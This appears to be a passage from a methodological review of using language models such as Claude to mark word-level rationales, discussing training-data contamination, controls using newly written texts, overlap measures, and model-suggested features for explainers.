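Models can memorize word-level annotations. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) shows ChatGPT reproducing the opening lines of a well-known news dataset, including the tags attached to each word. HateXplain's marks have been public since 2020, so Claude may have seen them before Mihaila used them to choose an annotator. If it had, its marks on HateXplain could still be correct, but they would be a poor guide to how well it marks texts without published rationales. Brandl and Eberle likewise can't rule out that their models had seen human rationales.

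The most recent evidence on contamination is fairly reassuring, but it concerns labels rather than rationales. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) removed words from benchmark texts and tested whether eight language models could still classify them. They found no link between a model's exposure to a text and how well it classified that text with words missing. They also had people check 368 new examples, based on material written after 1 September 2026, which none of the models could have seen. All eight models relied on the same kinds of shortcut in these examples as in the benchmark. Memorization therefore isn't needed to explain that behavior, but a model could still have memorized a published set of rationales.

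New texts are also the best control for rationales, but they may differ in difficulty from old ones. Teofili and colleagues created two datasets of fictional books and car parts, on which their models had F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.85, compared with 0.80 to 1.00 on five established datasets. Either contamination or harder questions could explain the difference. An evaluator of rationales can separate the two by having several people mark both old and new texts. If people agree with each other equally well on both, but the model matches them only on the old texts, memorization becomes a likely explanation.

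### Where model-written marks are defensible

The strongest case for using a model to mark words is to produce training data. *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass* (2025) describes training a system to judge whether one text supports another, which required marked passages. The researchers compared 15 models and 20 prompts on manually marked examples, then chose one combination to mark the training and development data. Its marks overlapped with the human ones by 69%, measured as the number of words marked by both divided by the number marked by either. By the same measure, Claude's F1 of 0.66 on SST-2 is an overlap of about 49%.

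Whether 49% is good enough depends on how well the trained system does on a test set that people marked without seeing any suggestions. If a network trained on Claude's marks matches those people better than one trained on a few hundred human rationales, Claude's marks are worth using despite their errors. The test texts should be new or unpublished, and at least two people should mark each one so that the network's score can be compared with a human score. Without such a test set, Claude's marks can't support a ranking of explainers.

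A language model can also suggest words for an explainer to test. Teofili and colleagues built ELLMER, which collects the words or fields a model lists most often under different prompts, then alters only those to see which ones change the answer. It was nearly as faithful as the full explainers and used far fewer tokens. But a search limited to the model's suggestions can miss shortcuts. If the model never lists "Anna" as a reason, the search may never test that name.
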